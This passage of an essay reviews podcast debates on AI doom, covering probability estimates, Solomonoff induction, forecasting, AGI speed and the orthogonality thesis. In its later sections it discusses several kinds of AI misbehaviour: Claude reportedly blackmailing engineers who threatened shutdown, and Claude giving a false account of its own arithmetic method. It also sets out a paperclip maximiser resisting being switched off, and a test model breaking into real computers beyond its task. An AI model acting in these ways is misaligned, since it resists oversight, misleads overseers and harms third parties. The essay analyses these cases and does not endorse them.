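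Meadows expected reinforcement learning to produce specialised tools, and some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using reinforcement learning heavily. The exception was a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers had not been focusing on.

### Why the hosts won't give a P(doom)

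Shapira asks every guest on his show for a P(doom), the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad. When he asked the Increments hosts in November 2024, Chugg said that any number he gave would change from day to day and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani said he objected on principle to putting numbers on his beliefs. He put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse, but he wouldn't say whether the chance of human extinction this century was above one in a million.

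Chugg explained the refusal by comparing asteroids with geopolitics. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision because they have counted asteroids and have physical theories of how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable model of how governments will behave over the next hundred years. He was worried about nuclear war, but he thought people should discuss the reasons for worrying without giving a probability.

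The hosts' standard example of misused probability is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in ten from AI and one in a million from asteroids and comets. A reader who divides one by the other will conclude that AI is 100,000 times as dangerous. Ord warns that his figures are rough, but the hosts are right that the division makes a guess look like a measurement. Masrani doesn't mind people rating the strength of their beliefs from one to ten, but he objects to calling the rating a probability and comparing it with a figure based on counting asteroids.

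Shapira replied that people can't avoid judging how big a risk is. He said he felt as if humanity were walking on a rickety bridge, and asked whether the bridge seemed solid to the hosts. Masrani said it did. Shapira then asked whether he would have said the same on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis, and Masrani admitted he wouldn't have.

That admission matters because decisions depend on such judgements. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs a billion dollars and would prevent a trillion-dollar loss, the threshold is one in a thousand. A government deciding whether to take it doesn't need an exact probability, but it does need to judge whether the risk is above or below one in a thousand. If it declines to judge, it will usually go without the precaution.

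Shapira made a similar point with a bet on the 2024 presidential election. He offered to put up $1,000 against the hosts' $10 and let them choose the candidate, and Chugg said he would take it. The bet is only worth taking if the chosen candidate has at least a 1% chance of winning, so by accepting, Chugg treated the chance as higher than that. Chugg agreed that he would stop accepting at some point, and by then they disagreed mostly about whether to call the result an expected value, a term Chugg didn't want to use because it suggested that the result came from data.

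### Bold theories and low probabilities

Masrani also used Popper's rule that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. The rule does apply to detailed scenarios. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true. *AI 2027* has far more than five steps, so it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. But P(doom) is the probability that AI destroys us in any way at all. That outcome is much less specific than any particular story of how it happens, so by Popper's rule it must be at least as probable as each story.

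Masrani concluded from the same rule, as Popper had, that scientists can't be aiming for high probability. The Bayesian reply is that successful predictions can make a bold theory probable. Suppose such a theory starts at 1% and predicts with certainty a series of results, each of which would have only a one in ten chance if the theory were false. Bayes' rule raises the theory's probability to 9% after the first success, 50% after the second and 91% after the third.

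### Solomonoff induction and the drunk's coin

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability for each theory. In principle, Shapira gets his from Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This method starts with every computer program that could predict the data and gives a program L bits long a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Each program's weight then rises or falls depending on how well it predicts, and the forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

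Shapira tested the hosts with an example. A drunk man at a party flips an ordinary quarter ten times and gets heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails. He says the coin always lands in this order. His theory is specific and fits the flips perfectly, while a fair coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them. Shapira asked why a follower of Deutsch wouldn't prefer the drunk man's theory.

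In Solomonoff's scheme, a program for the drunk's theory has to contain the sequence, which takes ten more bits and divides its weight by 1,024. That cancels the advantage the theory gets from fitting flips the drunk has already seen. Masrani said he would just flip the coin again. When Shapira didn't allow that, Chugg said the theory was implausible because a coin can't remember how it landed before. Shapira would call this knowledge a prior probability, and he put the chance that the coin was fair at about 97%. Chugg observed that Shapira had added a number to his reasons, which the hosts had not done.

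Both methods work on the coin, but Solomonoff's can't be carried out, because no computer can run every possible program and know which ones will ever finish. Shapira compared it to a chess program that searches every possible game. Such a program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to make a move, but writing it down was a first step towards programs that win. Chugg replied that people somehow come up with a few good ideas without searching through all the bad ones, and that Solomonoff's method doesn't explain how. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the hosts, since Masrani said he had no idea where conjectures come from and that finding out would amount to solving AGI.

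### What prediction markets can show

Shapira's best evidence that probability estimates are meaningful was the record of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. A market is well calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Shapira said that on Manifold, one of these sites, such events happened 68% of the time, on questions such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which have no set of past cases to count.

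Masrani answered that this holds only for forecasts up to about a year ahead, and Shapira felt that this conceded almost everything. It did concede something important, because the hosts had said that probabilities belong where there is a data set, and these useful probabilities came from people's judgement. But calibration alone isn't hard. Someone who gives every coin flip a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about how the next flip will land.

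Chugg therefore preferred to ask how often forecasters are right. He used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Chugg said that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, score about 0.2, and that this means they are right 60 to 65% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster with that score could be right anywhere from 60 to 72% of the time, so his estimate is at the low end. He said it would trouble him if superforecasters' accuracy climbed over the years to 75, 80 or 85%. Shapira objected that some events are too chaotic for anyone to predict that well, and Chugg replied that this was his point.

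Masrani then asked what odds the markets give for doom. Shapira answered that markets can't measure this well, since nobody would be around to collect the winnings. He proposed a bet that avoids this problem: the hosts would give him $1,000 now, and he would pay back double, plus interest, if the world still existed in 20 years. He put the chance that it wouldn't exist by then at about 50%, and said this figure came from reasoning about AI, not from any market. In their notes to the debate, Chugg and Masrani put superforecasters' P(doom) at about 1%. A good record of forecasting next year's news doesn't tell us which figure is closer to the truth.

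## Would a machine that could explain things be a superintelligent threat?

Chugg and Masrani think some AI is dangerous. In the first debate with Shapira, Masrani said he worried about autonomous weapons and face recognition, which would become very problematic if nobody talked about them. He dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. But he hadn't read everything by Yudkowsky, whose writing had convinced Shapira in 2007, and he asked Shapira to explain the argument for doom step by step.

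### The second debate

Shapira got his chance in the second debate, released eleven days later. The chapter on his high-level argument lasts about 15 minutes, according to the timestamps in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. The three men later spent 50 minutes on knowledge creation, creativity and stand-up comedy as a test for AI, and 14 minutes on AI's goals and how intelligence relates to morality.

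Comedy is a reasonable test because a comedian has to guess what strangers will find funny and drop the jokes that fail, much as scientists, in Popper's account, drop theories that fail. But developers could also train a model using laughter as the reward, so the hosts could still dismiss a funny model as another specialised tool.

When Shapira debated the science educator Justin Helps, he divided his argument into two questions: "Can AI kill us? And then if it can, will it?" The hosts' argument about creativity bears on the first. If it is right, scaled-up language models won't become AGI, but we can't infer from it how an AGI built some other way would behave. Deutsch thinks such a machine is possible.

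At the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira argued that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that we won't align the first such systems (give them goals compatible with ours), and that even if we did, the resulting equilibrium would be lethal. The creativity argument is an objection to the claim that superintelligence is coming soon. Masrani also objects to the idea that an AGI would be godlike, and Chugg partly disagrees with him on this.

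### How much would speed matter?

On Deep Dish, Meadows transcribed part of the hosts' argument about speed. Masrani said that a person with a laptop is already "thinking" at the speed of silicon. His example was why we sleep, a question that still has no definitive answer. Researchers can try hypotheses very quickly in simulation, but eventually they have to recruit volunteers, build apparatus and move shipping containers across oceans. At that point, he said, it doesn't matter how fast anyone thinks. He asked why a person with a supercomputer wasn't equivalent to the AGI that people fear.

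Chugg agreed that experiments will always be the bottleneck, but he thought an artificial mind running at close to the speed of light would still be very different from a human one. A calculator lets us do sums at its speed, so the question is whether we can hand over all of our thinking in the same way. A researcher who needs an hour to think about each simulation will get through eight in a working day, even if the computer runs each one in a second. Chugg imagined a copy of the Earth whose inhabitants had silicon brains, and asked whether the two societies wouldn't quickly diverge.

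Masrani accepted that speed matters, but he said the big step came with the invention of computers, and that the difference between a person with a computer and an AGI was negligible by comparison. Chugg said this was false, because people doing creative work still make the important connections in their own heads, "at the speed of meat".

Some invented numbers show when each of them is right. Suppose explaining sleep takes five year-long experiments, and a human team thinks for three months before each one. The project takes 75 months. An AGI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would finish the 15 months of thinking in about 11 hours, but the experiments would still take 60 months.

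Suppose the AGI thinks for a month before each experiment, the equivalent of 83 years of human thought, and designs two experiments that do the work of five. Or suppose the answer is already in published data, and a team would need 15 months of thought to notice it and a one-month experiment to confirm it.

| Invented case | Human team with computers | AGI thinking 1,000 times as fast | How many times sooner |
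|---|---|---|---|
| All five experiments are necessary | 75 months | 60 months | 1.25 |
| More thought replaces three experiments | 75 months | 26 months | 2.9 |
| The answer is in existing data | 16 months | 1 month | 16 |

So Masrani is right when each experiment has to wait for the one before it and thinking can't replace any of them, but Chugg is right when thinking can replace experiments, and mathematics may need no experiments at all. Eccles's work on the synapse partly supports each of them. Popper helped him turn a vague idea into one that an experiment could refute, but Eccles still had to wait until he could record from inside the cells.

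Meadows sided with Chugg, and the conversation left him less reassured than before. He thinks a good Popperian should value the thinking that comes before a test. An AGI that knew every book ever written, he thinks, could do an enormous amount of that thinking before it needed to check anything against the physical world. He still calls the idea of superintelligence incoherent because, he says, no knowledge is permanently beyond us and an AGI could teach us whatever it knew.

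People might still need a long time to learn what an AGI could teach them. An AGI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person does 2.7 years' worth of human thinking every day. If people could learn its results ten times as fast as they could have discovered them, they would need 100 days to catch up with each day's work. They would fall further behind every day, even though they could understand each result.

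An AI that wanted to do harm would also need people to cooperate. Danny, one of Shapira's listeners, made this point in a question that My Podcast Data reproduces. He compared the AI to a great football coach, who knows exactly what each player should do but would lose with a team of chimpanzees. An AI without a robot army would likewise have to rely on people. This limit is real but not very strict, since plenty of people already take instructions from employers they have never met.

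A catastrophe could also be slow. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira puts the chance of doom at 50% but the chance of "foom", an AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability, at 10%. If both figures cover the same period, at least 40 of the 50 percentage points come from futures without foom. Masrani's argument about bottlenecks is stronger against foom than against the slower routes to catastrophe.

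### Would an AGI listen to moral arguments?

A very fast AGI needn't be a threat if it wanted the right things. Meadows, following Deutsch, argues that an AGI would be a person like us because it would be a universal explainer. It could explain its goals, at least in principle, and good arguments could persuade it to change them. If its hard-wired instincts conflicted with its best moral explanations, it could work around the instincts or even reprogram itself, as he thinks people do.

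Chugg and Masrani agree that AGI requires explanatory creativity, but this moral argument comes from Deutsch and Meadows. In the conversation that Meadows transcribed, the hosts discuss neural networks and speed but not whether an AGI would come to share our values.

The argument conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. His standard example is a machine that is brilliant at everything but whose only goal is to make paperclips. Ali Afroz pointed out to Meadows that such a machine could explain perfectly well that it makes paperclips because its makers programmed it to. Meadows accepted that being able to explain a goal doesn't make the goal safe.

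Being able to change its goals wouldn't make the machine safe either, unless it had a reason to change them. It would judge any proposed change by how many paperclips would result, and it would probably make fewer if it started caring about people. Deutsch's followers can answer that arguments do lead humans to give up deeply held values. But humans start with many conflicting values, so someone who defends cruelty may also feel sympathy, and an argument can appeal to that. A machine with a single goal might have no other value to appeal to. The underlying disagreement is probably about whether an AGI could have a single fixed goal and still question everything else.

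Another concern is whether a machine that could explain things would be honest about its own reasoning. A reader called Jacob reminded Meadows that Claude had solved an arithmetic problem by an unfamiliar method and then described the conventional one. Meadows replied that this was irrelevant, since an AGI would be a completely different kind of thing from a language model. But people, who are universal explainers, also give false accounts of why they did something, sometimes without knowing it.

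The psychologist Lance S. Bush objected to a different part of the argument, Meadows's claim that people come up with moral explanations, criticise them and keep the best. Bush asked why this would make anyone's values converge, since no amount of explanation and criticism would make everyone agree on a favourite colour. Saying that the "best" moral explanations win seems to assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone prefers.

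Meadows declined to debate moral realism with a man who runs a blog against it, but he said Deutsch was one of his influences. Deutsch answers the old objection that no statement about what is the case can prove a statement about what ought to be. He says it holds moral claims to a standard that factual claims don't meet either, because observations don't prove scientific theories. Facts can, however, damage an explanation. A bestselling book by a slave would not have logically refuted the claim that providence intended black people to be slaves, but it would have ruined many people's explanations of why slavery was right, and might have led them to question their other beliefs about a good society.

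This is a good account of how people can make moral progress without proofs, but it is less helpful with a machine that has no interest in being moral. Meadows was also influenced by the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who holds that we know directly from experience that pleasure is good and suffering bad. Even if she is right, a machine could know that we suffer, agree that suffering is bad and carry on making paperclips. The argument works only if understanding a moral truth motivates whoever understands it to act on it.

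Some people expect intelligence to limit an AI's goals without making it moral. The pseudonymous writer Lumpenspace debated orthogonality with Shapira and denied that intelligence tends toward morality. One chapter of their debate covers the idea that an AI would find filling the world with paperclips too boring to do. This is little comfort, because an AI might find people boring too.

Both sides sometimes overstate what the orthogonality thesis proves. The thesis is that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Igor, another of Meadows's readers, thought the thesis might be logically true and that current models still understand human values reasonably well because they learned from human writing. He was less sure that this would last once later stages of training came to dominate. A model can understand our values without sharing them, but that understanding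 should make them easier to teach.

### A serial killer who thinks at light speed

If the worry is that we can't force an AGI to do exactly what we want, Meadows said, then we already live with that problem, because we can't force each other either. Serial killers and dictators are universal explainers whom a good argument could in principle persuade.

Jacob accepted the comparison but thought the difference in degree was decisive, because serial killers think at human speed and we can lock them up. Afroz added that, because of human genetics, strangers normally have little to fear from one another, but he would worry about a random person who suddenly gained superhuman powers. Someone powerful enough no longer needs anyone's goodwill, although even most dictators can't ignore public opinion altogether.

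Meadows admitted that he had no proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath, and said that the arguments against AI doom hadn't reassured him. He is now more willing than Deutsch to take precautions. He sees the existence of "misaligned" humans, and the suffering our species has inflicted on other intelligent animals, as good reasons for caution. Ideally, he wants very capable AI tools but no successor species for now. Overall, he moved slightly closer to the doomers, though he also became more confident in some of his objections to them.

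That conclusion is sensible. If an AGI would be a person, how it treats us will depend on its character and power, as it does with other people. Deutsch's theory gives some reason to hope that its character would be good, but Chugg's argument about speed suggests it could have far more power than any one of us.

### Does it need to want to survive?

An AI could resist being switched off without hating us or valuing its own existence. A user called Missing_Minus explained this to Meadows with the paperclip machine again. The machine would try to keep running because that would let it make far more paperclips. The same reasoning, called instrumental convergence, applies to most goals, and to gaining money and computing power as well as surviving. It makes a bad outcome easier to reach, because even a slight mistake in the AI's goal could bring its interests into conflict with ours.

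Meadows accepts all this for agents, but he doesn't think language models will become agents. He says an agent needs at least a standing reward signal, a state that persists while it pursues an objective, and a way of acting on the world. Language models have frozen weights, and each instance is short-lived. When people worried that Claude had blackmailed engineers who threatened to shut it down, he answered that researchers had prompted it to play-act, and that Claude "happily dies billions of times a day" without complaint.

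His list of requirements is reasonable, but developers can meet much of it without inventing a new kind of mind. They can save a model's notes between sessions and connect it to a computer where it can run programs and send messages. Even if the weights stay frozen, a goal written in the prompt can guide the model throughout the task. Play-acting can also do harm, because a model that acts out blackmail using a real email account sends its victim a real threat.

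### Tool or superintelligence?

The hosts returned to these questions in April 2026 with Wright, whose forthcoming book, *The God Test*, is about AI as a "coming cosmic reckoning". The hosts, who said they ganged up on him, discussed with him where he stood between fear and awe of AI, whether language models have decoded the meaning in language, and whether AI is better seen as a tool or as superintelligence.

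Wright had already argued that AIs do understand things, in a post that Shapira recommends in the notes to an earlier episode (in My Podcast Data). The difficulty with this view is that a model trained only on text has access to how words relate to each other, but not to what they refer to. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would have the same trouble. But the relations between words carry a lot of information about the world. Someone with enough distances between towns could draw an accurate map without visiting any of them, though the distances alone wouldn't show whether the map was a mirror image.

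Who is right about meaning may not matter much to the question of danger, because a program that writes a convincing fraudulent email can empty a bank account whether or not it knows what money is.

It matters more whether AI stays under its users' control, as a tool does. Suppose a company tests a model by telling it to break into a simulated network, but has mistakenly connected it to the internet. If the model carries on despite signs that its surroundings are real, it may break into a stranger's computers. People would have set the task, as they do with a tool, but the model would do damage nobody had asked for, without needing superintelligence or a wish to survive.
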